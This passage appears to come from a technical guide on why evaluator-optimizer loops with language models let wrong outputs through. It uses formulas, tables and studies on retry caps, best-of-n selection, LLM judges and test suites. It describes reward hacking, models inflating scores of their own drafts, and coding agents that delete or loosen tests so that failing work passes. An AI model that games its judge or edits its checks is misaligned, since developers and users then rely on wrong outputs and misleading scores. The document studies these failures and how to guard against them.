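Requiring a new draft to win by a margin reduces the effect of luck. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that keeps the current draft unless a new one gets at least five more of the evaluator's eight votes. With the poor Llama evaluator, the rule got 79.3% of problems right, 45 points more than choosing the draft with the most votes. In other conditions, its effect ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The rule also rejects some real improvements. Under the favourable conditions, it got 81.0% right, compared with 87.5% for always revising five times.

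A developer can also choose among the saved drafts with a second check that played no part in the revisions. A draft that scored well by exploiting a gap in the first check may then lose to a better one. But once the second check helps choose the output, it is no longer held out, and the developer needs a third check to measure how often the returned drafts are wrong.

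## Why more rounds can let wrong outputs through

The share of returned outputs that are wrong often rises with the number of rounds, for four separate reasons. A loop that keeps retrying will eventually produce a bad draft that the evaluator accepts. Feedback can steer the generator towards whatever the evaluator rewards. The evaluator can miss the same mistakes that the generator tends to make. And an agent with access to the check may change it.

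Retrying and shared mistakes need different remedies. For example, a lower cap on rounds limits how many wrong outputs get through by retrying, but it doesn't stop a mistake shared by the generator and evaluator from passing in round one.

### Retrying until a bad draft passes

Three numbers are enough to work out the effect of retrying. Let *p* be the chance that a draft is correct, *a* the true-accept rate (the share of correct drafts that pass, or 1 minus the false-reject rate), and *f* the false-accept rate. A round ends the loop with a correct output with probability *p* × *a*, and with a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. So:

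share of accepted outputs that are correct = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The evaluator from the estimates of run length passes 95% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. On the easy task, where half the drafts are good, 90% of accepted outputs are correct. On the hard task, where 5% are good, only 33% are. The evaluator has the same error rates on both tasks, but the hard task produces 19 bad drafts for every good one, so the evaluator accepts about two bad drafts for each good one it accepts.

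For a single task of known difficulty, the chance that an accepted output is correct doesn't depend on the round in which it passed. On the hard task, that chance is 33% in round one and still 33% in round twenty. Extra rounds do harm here because they turn unfinished tasks into accepted outputs, two thirds of which are wrong.

In a batch of mixed difficulty, outputs accepted in later rounds are also less likely to be correct. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Of the outputs accepted in round one, 78% are correct. The share falls to 72% in round two, 64% in round three, 55% in round four and 48% in round five. By round five, most easy tasks have finished, and the hard tasks still running outnumber the easy ones by more than ten to one.

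The next table follows 1,000 such tasks under different caps.

| Cap | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 261 | 73 | 666 |
| 5 rounds | 531 | 225 | 244 |
| 10 rounds | 583 | 309 | 108 |
| 20 rounds | 611 | 366 | 23 |
| No cap | 619 | 381 | 0 |

Raising the cap from 10 rounds to 20 adds 28 correct outputs and 57 wrong ones, and the people who receive them can't tell which are which. Someone who counts only correct outputs will still always prefer a higher cap, because that number never falls as the cap rises.

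The best cap on rounds therefore depends on how much harm a wrong output does. If a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, another round is worth running only while more than half of the outputs it accepts are correct. In this batch, that means four rounds, even if computing is free. If a wrong output does four times that much harm, more than 80% of the accepted outputs must be correct. In round one only 78% are, so the loop shouldn't run on this batch without a better evaluator.

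Impossible tasks are the extreme case, because every draft is wrong. A perfect evaluator would reject them all until the loop reached its round limit. With a 10% false-accept rate, there is an 88% chance that a draft passes within 20 rounds.

### Requiring two accepts

An obvious repair is to run the check again and accept a draft only if it passes both times. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out what this buys. Their Theorem 5 covers a program that retries a step until a draft passes all of *t* checks. In the symbols used here, it gives:

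wrong acceptances per correct one = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (*f*/*a*)^*t*

mean rounds = 1 / (*p* × *a*^*t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*^*t*)

Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted draft is wrong by *f*/*a*, which is about 0.105 for this evaluator. Repeating a check helps only if *f* is smaller than *a*, meaning the evaluator passes good drafts more often than bad ones.

On the hard task, requiring a second independent accept raises the share of correct outputs from 33% to 83%, and the mean number of rounds from 7 to 18. Most of the extra rounds are needed to find a correct draft. With one draft in 20 correct, even a perfect evaluator would need 20 rounds on average, so the original loop averaged seven only because it accepted wrong drafts. The second check adds little work because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the program can stop checking a draft at its first rejection. Here, the second check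 runs on only 14% of drafts.

This reasoning assumes that the checks make independent errors, but two calls to the same judge don't. A second call may catch a fault that the first missed by chance. But if the judge can't detect that a function fails on an empty list, the second call will miss that fault too.

A corollary of the theorem allows for this by giving each draft its own chance of passing. Suppose that 8 of every 100 bad drafts contain a fault the judge can never detect, so they always pass. The other 92 each pass about 2% of the time, which keeps the overall false-accept rate at about 10%. This judge looks identical to the one above when measured on single verdicts.

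| Accepts required | Correct, independent errors | Mean rounds | Correct, with a blind spot | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 7.0 | 33% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 83% | 18.3 | 37% | 8.2 |
| 3 | 98% | 22.8 | 36% | 8.4 |

With the blind spot, the judge has rejected nearly all the bad drafts it can catch by the second call. The third call makes things slightly worse, because it rejects another 5% of good drafts and hardly any more bad ones. A developer can find out which column applies by running the judge twice on the same labelled bad outputs and counting how many pass both times. About 1% should pass both times if the errors are independent, compared with 8% with the blind spot in this example.

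The theorem also covers jobs with several steps, where each accepted output becomes the input of the next. Ten easy steps in a row, each with a 90% chance of a correct output, all come out right only 37% of the time. Two independent accepts per step raise that to 90%, and the number of drafts only from 19 to 22. As the chain gets longer, each step needs more checks to keep the whole job equally reliable, and each check rejects some good drafts. The number of drafts per step therefore grows roughly as a power of the chain's length:

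exponent = −ln(*a*) / ln(*a*/*f*)

For this evaluator the exponent is 0.02, so a chain 100 times as long needs only about 11% more drafts per step. If the evaluator rejects 20% of good drafts and passes 12% of bad ones, the exponent is 0.12 and the longer chain needs about 70% more drafts per step.

Another corollary is that returning an unaccepted draft when the loop reaches its cap raises the share of wrong outputs. Suppose the hard task has a cap of five rounds and one accept is enough. Of every 100 runs, 18 end with a correct accepted output, 36 with a wrong accepted output, and 46 without an acceptance. If the program returns the last draft of those 46 runs as though it were finished, nearly all of those drafts are wrong, and the share of wrong outputs rises from about two-thirds to 82%.

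### What happened with programming tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of retrying on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. The few tests that come with each problem served as the evaluator. They counted a program as correct if it also passed the much larger test suites that other researchers had written for the same problems, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A false accept here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the larger suite.

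They used at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models ranged from small open ones, such as CodeGen and Code Llama, to GPT-4o. The models saw no feedback, so they were only retrying.

The less often a model's first program was correct, the larger the share of its passing programs that were false accepts, and the relationship was nearly linear. This limits what retrying can achieve. If a strong model gets 85% of problems right at the first attempt, and only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are right, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. For several of the models tested, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

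Coding problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 from MBPP, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

The errors were ordinary. Asked for the positive numbers in a list, CodeGen wrote a program that also rounded them down to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Code Llama's program for sorting a list of number words dropped the duplicates. Some cases are debatable because the problem doesn't say what to do with an empty list, but the larger test suite accepts only one answer. The false accepts were also worse in ways that no test measured, and they followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less closely.

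Stroebl and colleagues then looked for the best cap on the number of attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a false accept lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a problem with no passing program scored nothing. They shuffled the 200 programs for each problem 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every cap up to 200, treating computing as free. When a false accept lost 4 points, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. Across their results, the best cap was often below ten, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

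The optimum is finite only because false accepts are penalized. Without that penalty, more attempts can't lower the score, just as the number of correct outputs in the table of caps never falls. The optimum also varied between models, for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify. False accepts rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best caps were far higher when the penalty was small.

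They explain this with the same mixture of easy and hard tasks as above, using measured values. On HumanEval, 58% of the problems were easy for Llama 3.1 8B, which solved them 87% of the time. It solved the other 42% only 13% of the time. The original tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply that 84% of the programs accepted in the first round are correct, falling to 58% in the second and 42% in the third. The best cap is two attempts if accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, and one attempt if it does twice as much harm.

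### What later work adds

The models in that experiment are now old, and HumanEval is too easy to distinguish current ones. The curve for GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, was already nearly flat, because it solved most problems on the first try and retrying added few passing outputs, right or wrong. The specific caps won't carry over to a new model, but the same cause will apply wherever some tasks are hard for that model.

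Meir and colleagues have since proved more generally that, whatever the mix of task difficulties, each rejection lowers the chance that the next independent attempt will be both correct and accepted. The proof assumes that the evaluator's error rates are the same for every task and add up to less than 100%.

They also added random errors to a perfect evaluator and let Llama 3.1 8B retry until nearly every question had an accepted answer. When the evaluator accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones, the model ended with correct accepted answers to 97% of school mathematics problems. When the evaluator accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, that figure was 90%. On 500 harder multiple-choice questions from several academic subjects, it was at least 84% with the first evaluator and 63% with the second. Practically every one of these harder questions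 had an accepted answer with the second evaluator, so more than a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

Oddly, when the program in the same simulation finished each question before starting the next, the inaccurate evaluator raised the share of questions answered correctly after 1,500 attempts from 30% to 63%. False accepts ended the long runs on hard questions, which left more attempts for easier ones. A cap on attempts per question would do the same without adding wrong answers to the accepted ones.

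Zhao and colleagues gave a current model, GPT-6 Astra, 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, where each answer went into the next problem. When the model solved a whole chain in a single call, 64 of the 70 chains were correct throughout. When it took one problem at a time and a second call accepted or rejected each answer, all 70 chains were correct. The two set-ups differed in more than the check, and six chains is a small gap, but the formula predicts such a gap for a model that rarely makes mistakes. In another experiment, on long arithmetic, the model's error rate varied so sharply from one step to the next that a single average rate didn't describe the data, which is a reason to distrust any forecast that uses one *p* for a whole batch.

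### Steering towards the score

So far, every draft has been a fresh attempt, so the evaluator's errors have stayed the same from round to round. In a loop with feedback, the generator receives the reasons the last draft failed, and it can use them to fix the fault or only to hide it. For example, if a program fails a test because it should have returned 7 for the input 3, the generator can correct the formula, or it can leave the formula wrong and add a line that returns 7 whenever the input is 3.

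Feedback can therefore raise both *p* and *f*. The odds that an accepted output is correct are:

correct acceptances per wrong one = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*f*

If the true-accept rate stays the same, feedback makes accepted outputs more reliable only when it multiplies the odds of a correct draft by more than it multiplies the false-accept rate. Suppose feedback raises the share of correct drafts on the hard task from 5% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 4.75. If the false-accept rate triples to 30%, the share of accepted outputs that are correct rises from 33% to 44%. If the false-accept rate instead rises sixfold to 60%, that share falls from 33% to 28%. A developer should therefore also measure the evaluator's error rates on some drafts from later rounds.

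Researchers have studied the effects of optimizing for a score mostly through *best-of-n*, where a program generates *n* independent drafts and returns the one with the highest score. This method uses no feedback, so it isn't strictly steering, but a larger *n* pushes the output towards higher scores, as more rounds of feedback would, and the drafts are easy to analyse. As Stroebl and colleagues note, Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that optimizing against a *reward model* (a model trained to score outputs) can make true performance worse. True performance typically rises at first, because higher-scoring drafts are better, then falls as the program increasingly picks drafts that the scorer overrates.

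To see how more rounds can let wrong outputs through, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a draft's true quality equals its score, except that the top 2% of scores all go to worthless drafts that exploit a gap in the evaluator.

| Drafts generated | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
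| 50 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

Seven drafts is the best number. With 100, there is an 87% chance that at least one exploits the gap, and any draft that does outscores all those that don't.

A loop that stops at a score threshold has a similar problem. At a threshold of 0.90, it takes 10 rounds on average, and 80% of the drafts it accepts are honest. At 0.95, it takes 20 rounds and 60% are honest. At 0.98, it takes 50 rounds and none are honest. A developer who raises the threshold in response to bad outputs would get longer runs and worse results.

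Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. They define a *hacking threshold*, the point beyond which more optimization keeps raising the score but lowers true quality. They also describe four ways true quality can change as *n* grows: it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

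Their main theorem is that the curve turns at most once. As printed, it applies to any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the only good drafts are those between the 90th and 95th percentiles by score and those in the top 0.01%. The chance that best-of-*n* returns a good draft is 5% with one draft, 26% with 14, 2% with 100, and almost 100% with 100,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem is safer to apply where quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the table above.

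A single turning point would be useful because a program could search for it. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune does this, but it needs a sample of drafts with both their scores and their true quality, so the developer has to label some outputs, as when estimating an evaluator's error rates. Another option is to follow the score less strictly. *Soft* best-of-*n* picks a draft at random but gives higher-scoring drafts a better chance, so one overrated draft doesn't always win.

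The rise and fall also appears on real tasks. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-*n* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as the number of drafts increases. The paper's own method, which treats scores more pessimistically, kept improving over the same range.

### Mistakes that the generator and the judge share

When the same model writes and judges, the bad drafts that pass are more likely to be the ones whose mistakes the model can't recognize. A simple calculation of the risk from retrying misses this because it assumes that bad drafts pass at random. The model can accept a bad draft early, for example by approving a wrong date that it learned in training, so a run that ends in round one isn't always safer than one that ends in round five.

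More rounds let more wrong outputs through when the generator's answers vary more than the judge's verdicts. Suppose the generator gives the right date 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, while the judge always rejects the right date and accepts the wrong one. Without a loop, 60% of the outputs would be right. With the loop, no run can end with the right date, and the share of runs that have ended with the wrong one rises from 40% after one round to 92% after five.

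Meir and colleagues' proof excludes this case because the judge's error rates on this question add up to 200%. A judge can have excellent average error rates and still do worse than a coin toss on a particular question, and the averages won't reveal it. If the loop's record shows the judge repeatedly rejecting one answer and then accepting a different one, the judge may be wrong on that question, and a person or a search engine should settle which answer is right.

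Extra drafts don't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues note that an average error rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts help unless we also know how the errors are related. If five drafts always make the same mistakes, a vote among them is no more accurate than one draft.

Pombal and colleagues found that using judges from other model families helps only partly. A test, a retrieved document or a calculation is a better second check because its errors have different causes from a judge model's errors.

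### Changing the check

An agent that can edit files can often edit the tests too. It can delete a failing test, loosen it, or change a setting so that the test doesn't run. The evaluator then reports a pass even though the output may not meet the requirement.

Even a small chance that the agent disables a test adds up over a long run. Suppose a task is impossible, intact tests never pass a bad program, and the agent has a 1% chance in each round of disabling the test that is blocking it. The chance of a false accept is then 18% within 20 rounds and 63% within 100. On the hard task, where a correct draft passes in 4.75% of rounds, about one accepted output in six would come from a disabled test. That share grows as tasks get harder, because correct drafts become rarer.

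A developer can prevent most of this by keeping the tests where the agent can't write to them and restoring the original copy before every check. Telling the agent to leave the tests alone is less reliable, because it may not comply.

Developers change checks too. After many rejections, they may decide that a criterion was too strict and remove it. That may well be right, since OpenAI's audits found many tests that reject correct code. But the error rates measured before the change no longer apply, so developers need to measure them again.

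### When extra rounds do no harm

If the evaluator never accepts a wrong output, extra rounds take time and money but can't produce a false accept. Zhao and colleagues prove that with a perfect check, independent attempts and no cap on attempts, the program always ends with a correct output, after an average of 1/*p* attempts, where *p* is the chance that an attempt is correct. Stroebl and colleagues observe that even if the evaluator rejects some correct drafts, the program can keep generating drafts until a correct one passes, unless the evaluator rejects every possible correct draft.

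A proof checker is close to a perfect check if the formal statement is right. But if the generator also translates the problem into that statement, it may write an easier one and give a valid proof of that. The output then passes without solving the original problem, as can happen with any imperfect check.

For most other evaluators, the false-accept rate is above zero, and how low it needs to be depends on the task. Suppose a developer wants 95% of accepted outputs to be correct and the evaluator passes 95% of good drafts:

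| Share of drafts that are correct | Highest tolerable false-accept rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.26% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

An evaluator that is just good enough for the easy task would need a false-accept rate 19 times lower for the hard one. Confirming such a low rate is also difficult. To be 95% sure that it is below 0.26%, the developer would have to label about 1,140 bad outputs and find that the evaluator accepted none of them. It may be easier to raise *p* with a stronger model or a smaller task, because a 5% false-accept rate is enough if half the drafts are correct.

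When a sound check takes a lot of compute, a loop can use a lighter one most of the time. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a chain of 1,020 steps, where each draft has a 5% chance of being wrong. The lighter check takes a fifth as much compute as a draft, passes 1% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of right ones. The perfect check takes as much compute as two drafts and can cover several steps at once, but if it finds an error, the program has to redo all of those steps.

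Using only the perfect check, about every five steps, takes the equivalent of 1.81 drafts per step. Using only the imperfect check, which takes less work, twice on every draft takes 1.63 and leaves up to a 5% chance of an error somewhere in the chain. The best combination runs the imperfect check once on every draft and the perfect check every 51 steps. It takes 1.41 drafts per step, and the final output is always correct.

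## What happens when a language model is the judge

Stroebl and colleagues could find false accepts by running more tests on the programs their evaluator had passed. Essays have no such tests, so researchers have to pay people to grade the drafts too if they want to find out whether a judge's rising scores reflect better writing.

### The essay-editing experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran an evaluator-optimizer loop on 23 personal essays from college applications. One model played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role but the same scoring guide. The judge commented on an essay and scored it from 1 to 10, both overall and for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The author rewrote the essay using the comments and scores, and the judge assessed the new version. Each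 run produced five new versions.

Pan and colleagues then hired 23 people to grade the essays with that guide. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught humanities. Three people graded each version without seeing the judge's comments, and nobody graded two versions from the same run. The model also scored the essays in separate calls as an "offline judge", which was given one essay at a time and did not affect the rewriting.

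With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and stayed high, while the human scores stagnated and fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. The exception was conventions (grammar and punctuation), where the judge's and human scores kept rising together.

With GPT-4, the effect was weaker. The human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds, but both were rising by the end.

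A sample run in Pan and colleagues' paper shows that a score can rise without much improvement in the essay. A student whose teammates never came to practice writes, "I felt a shadow enveloping me." The judge gave the essay 5 for details and asked for more vivid sensory description. The rewrite replaced the shadow with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment", which is less vivid, yet the score for details rose to 8. Two rounds later, the author model returned the previous version word for word, and the judge lowered its score for details from 9 to 7. One score is therefore weak evidence, and the experiment's conclusions rest on averages over many essays.

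### Shared history as a cause

Pan and colleagues suspected that the judge's scores drifted because both roles were reading the same conversation. They let the author and the judge each see either the last round or the last three, which makes four settings. With 23 essays in each, that came to 92 runs per model. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

| | Judge sees one round | Judge sees three rounds |
|---|---|---|
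| **Author sees one round** | Clear gap between judge and humans | No significant gap |
| **Author sees three rounds** | No significant gap | Largest gap |

The length of the history alone can't explain this pattern. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the prompts contained more history than when both saw one, but the gap was smaller.

Pan and colleagues suggest similar prompts as an explanation. The author and judge are the same model and differ only in their instructions. As the shared conversation grows, those instructions make up a smaller part of each prompt, so the two calls receive nearly the same text and may misread the scoring guide in the same way.

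The offline judge's scores fit this explanation. That judge was also GPT-3.5, so it should have overrated the rewritten essays too if the problem were flaws that GPT-3.5 can't recognize. Something in the conversation must have raised the scores given there. A wrong date learned in training is a different problem, because the model may accept it even in a fresh call.

The evidence about mismatched histories is less secure, because a real gap can fail to reach statistical significance. If the difference between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across essays, a test with 23 essays would miss an average gap of half a point about two times in three. It is also unclear why two extra rounds in one prompt should prevent the problem when both roles still share the latest round.

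The evaluator in Anthropic's cookbook code receives as little context as the offline judge did, while Claude Code's `/goal` evaluator is closer to the settings with shared history. But the `/goal` evaluator is usually a different model from the agent and often checks a definite condition. The essay experiment did not test either difference.

### Self-bias over ten rounds

Scores can also inflate when the model sees very little history. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models criticise and revise their own work for up to ten rounds, with only the latest draft or feedback in the prompt. They measured *self-bias*, the amount by which a model overrates its own output:

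self-bias = average of (model's score − true score)

The main task was translating sentences into English from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. Having people grade every translation would have been too expensive, so the "true" score usually came from a program that compares a translation with a reference version.

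Self-bias grew as the models revised. As a check, one graduate student graded 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before and after ten rounds of revision. The translations had not measurably improved, but self-bias had risen from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini. GPT-3.5's rose less, from 19.6 to 21.9, but it had little room to rise on a 25-point scale.

GPT-4 first translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two revisions, the translation was "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was −11 both times, but the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0. In another run, a separate model with access to the reference translation marked the errors without correcting them, and GPT-4 reached a human score of −1 in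 two revisions.

Some of the growth in self-bias may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues' loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous draft, which favors revisions the model happened to overrate. Self-bias could therefore grow even if the model became no more lenient. The same can happen whenever a program returns the draft with the highest score.

Xu and colleagues saw a similar rise without any revision. When LLaMA2-7B, a small model, chose the translation it rated highest from 32 independent attempts, its self-bias was 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 for a single translation. In the essay experiment, each rewrite replaced the previous version without any such selection, so lucky scores could not accumulate in the same way.

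A paraphrasing test suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini rewrote another system's translations in their own style. Quality fell, but the models rated the changes as improvements, and self-bias rose for all three. Revision did make the models' own translations more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic measure, and their scores may partly reflect this.

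### What counts as a failure

Pan and colleagues define reward hacking as a divergence between the judge's scores and human scores under the same guide. Xu and colleagues instead measure how much a model overrates its work, which can be a lot even before the first revision. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds a stricter sign of trouble, where the judge's score rises while true quality falls. The following made-up scores show how these measures can disagree:

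| Judge's score | Human score | Judge overrates the final draft | Gap grows | Quality falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 → 8 | 6 → 7 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 → 9 | 6 → 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 → 9 | 6 → 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, a developer could correct the scores by subtracting one point. A fixed bias like this shifts the judge's whole curve by a constant, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of model training, looks for a growing gap. In the second row, the judge exaggerates the improvement, but the user still gets a better draft. The user has a reason to prefer the original only in the third row.

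Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues studied a fourth kind of failure in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). According to Jane Pan and colleagues, a model in that study repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, with simulated people in place of real ones, and the tweets became more toxic. The engagement score may have been accurate, since toxic posts can attract replies, but it didn't account for toxicity. Comparing predicted and actual engagement wouldn't reveal this problem, so a developer would have to measure toxicity separately.

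### Tests with newer models

All the models in these experiments are now out of date. Later studies use newer ones, but most test a different kind of loop, and few use human graders.

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the original design. Its agent revised 30 machine-learning papers, most of them rejected by a conference, over five rounds. The agent could edit the text, change the code and run new experiments. An AI reviewer read each version with no memory of earlier ones, and its comments guided the next revision. A second AI system, Stanford Reviewer, also scored the papers, but the agent never saw its reviews.

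For the best version of each paper, the average score from the reviewer that guided the revisions rose by 1.16 points, from 5.37 to 6.53. The average from Stanford Reviewer, an outside system, rose by 0.65, from 5.50 to 6.15. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved, and the outside scores support this, though no human regraded the papers. But the outside gain was only 56% as large, so part of the rise may be specific to the guiding reviewer. The two systems may also use their scales differently, and some of each gain is due to luck, because only the best of several versions was counted.

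The guiding reviewer judged that the agent had resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments, evidence or presentation, but only 2 of 18 objections about novelty or significance, so it had not simply become more lenient. Vats and colleagues checked the novelty objections that remained after the last round. Fourteen cited earlier work, and in every case the cited papers existed and supported the objection.

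In *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), human experts compared papers before and after revision and preferred the revised version 79% of the time. The judge's rubric came from a search for criteria that predict how often a paper will be cited. The loop was instructed to change only the presentation, not the results, and it continued from the highest-scoring version. The experts' preference is good evidence that a loop with a rubric judge can improve writing. Because they compared the revised papers only with the originals, it does not show how much the later rounds added, or whether the judge's scores rose faster than quality.

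Higher scores are hard to interpret without outside grading. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), revising rejected papers in response to AI reviews raised the scores of human-written papers by 0.36 points and AI-written ones by 0.30. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that automated rewriting raised an AI reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers, though its default editing prompt had no significant effect. It recommends that human reviewers grade both the original and edited versions, which would show whether the edits improved the papers or only raised the AI reviewer's scores.

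*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a clearer example of a score that rose without better work. The loop revised a reusable prompt rather than a single output. A model checked documents for legal problems and explained its findings, and a judge compared the explanations with a human reviewer's. An optimizer rewrote the first model's prompt so that every explanation began with wording the judge was more likely to pass. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at finding problems. When such a prompt is reused, the explanations for every later document begin with the same empty wording.

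Wahi also reports a more encouraging result from a set of 100 contract cases. Optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that guided the changes and by 10.5 points on the other 19, though the second gain amounts to only two cases. A language model judged both groups, so wording that made it more likely to pass an output could have raised both rates without improving the outputs. Testing on new cases can show whether a prompt was fitted too closely to the old ones, but detecting this problem requires a check that doesn't rely on the same judge.

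The rubric may also be flawed. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) gave models flawed instructions for creative writing and coding tasks, and the models initially exploited the flaws 50 to 70% of the time. A more accurate judge would not help, because outputs that exploit the flaws would still earn high scores under the instructions as written.

### Different models and separate judges

The evaluator and the optimizer can be different models. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) varied the sizes of the generator, critic and reviser separately, and found that the critic's size made little difference. Even the smallest critic, Qwen3-0.6B, raised performance on a meeting-planning benchmark by about 10 percentage points over revision without criticism. A small critic can therefore give useful comments, but the experiment did not measure whether it could tell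 when the loop should stop.

A different model may still accept the same errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models to satisfy their own judgments on school mathematics problems, with their reasoning suppressed. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, and a panel that required agreement from three families still accepted 55% of them. Training changes the model itself and pushes it much harder to satisfy the judge than a few rounds of revision would, so these figures don't predict the error rate of an ordinary loop.

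In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a loop in which one Claude agent designed web pages and a separate one opened each page in a browser, tried it out, and graded its design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The engineer ran 5 to 15 rounds per design. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, and later versions tended to be better overall, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run. In one run, the first nine rounds led to a polished but predictable page for a museum website. The tenth replaced it with a 3D gallery that visitors could walk through, so a cap of nine rounds would have missed the most original design.

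When early versions of the evaluator checked whole applications, they found real problems but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. To make the evaluator stricter, the engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed its prompt. This made it more useful, but the same person shaped its standards and judged the results, relying on their own taste for both.

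### Weighing the objections

The 2024 experiments are strong evidence that scores can drift away from quality, but their samples are too small to show reliably how often this happens or how many rounds it takes.

Xu and colleagues also found growing self-bias on tasks with checkable results, where it can't be explained by a difference in taste between judge and graders, as it might be for essays. One task was solving mathematics problems with known answers. Another was writing a text using about 30 given words, where a program could check whether every word appeared. On the writing task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that used every word rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, but the model's estimate of its improvement rose much faster.

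Human graders disagree with one another, which makes a gap between their scores and the judge's harder to measure. Random disagreement alone would not make human scores fall as the judge's scores rise, especially when each person grades only one version from a run. A shared dislike of machine-written prose could have that effect, because each rewrite moves further from the student's voice. The offline judge's agreement with the humans is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

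Newer LLM judges can agree closely with human graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. The models agreed with the human graders 79.4 to 81.3% on a measure that balances both kinds of error, which is within the range other studies report between human graders. But the graders assessed responses against a fixed rubric, so the figures don't show whether agreement would hold after a response had been revised several times to satisfy one judge.

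More capable models seem less prone to the problem in some tests. GPT-4 showed less of it than GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment. In Xu and colleagues' translation tests, the largest LLaMA2 model's self-bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the two smaller models' self-bias kept growing. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that extra rounds improved a 14-billion-parameter model's results on tasks graded by GPT-4.1, while smaller models' results stayed flat or got worse.

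Some of this improvement may come from testing strong models on tasks that are easy for them. Zhou points out that the gap between a judge's pass rate and the model's true accuracy can't exceed 100% minus that accuracy, because a pass rate can't go above 100%. However lenient the judge, the gap is at most 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, but it can reach 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

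Developers have the most reason to use a loop on tasks that the model often gets wrong, and this gap can grow larger on those tasks. The engineer at Anthropic found that after an upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the evaluator was no longer worth its cost on tasks the new model handled reliably alone, but still helped on harder parts. A person may also need longer to find the faults in those parts. Even after several rounds of tuning, the evaluator missed bugs deep inside the finished applications, and someone who opened only the first screen could easily miss them too.

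## What happens when a test suite is the judge

A test suite normally gives the same program the same result no matter how long the conversation gets, so a rising pass rate means that the program does more of what the tests check. But tests cover only part of what a large program has to do, and an agent that can read the tests can identify that part.

The false accepts that Stroebl and colleagues found on HumanEval were in functions short enough to read in a minute. Coding agents now write programs of tens of thousands of lines, which few developers will read in full, so the tests may be the only check.

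### Visible and hidden tests of the same program

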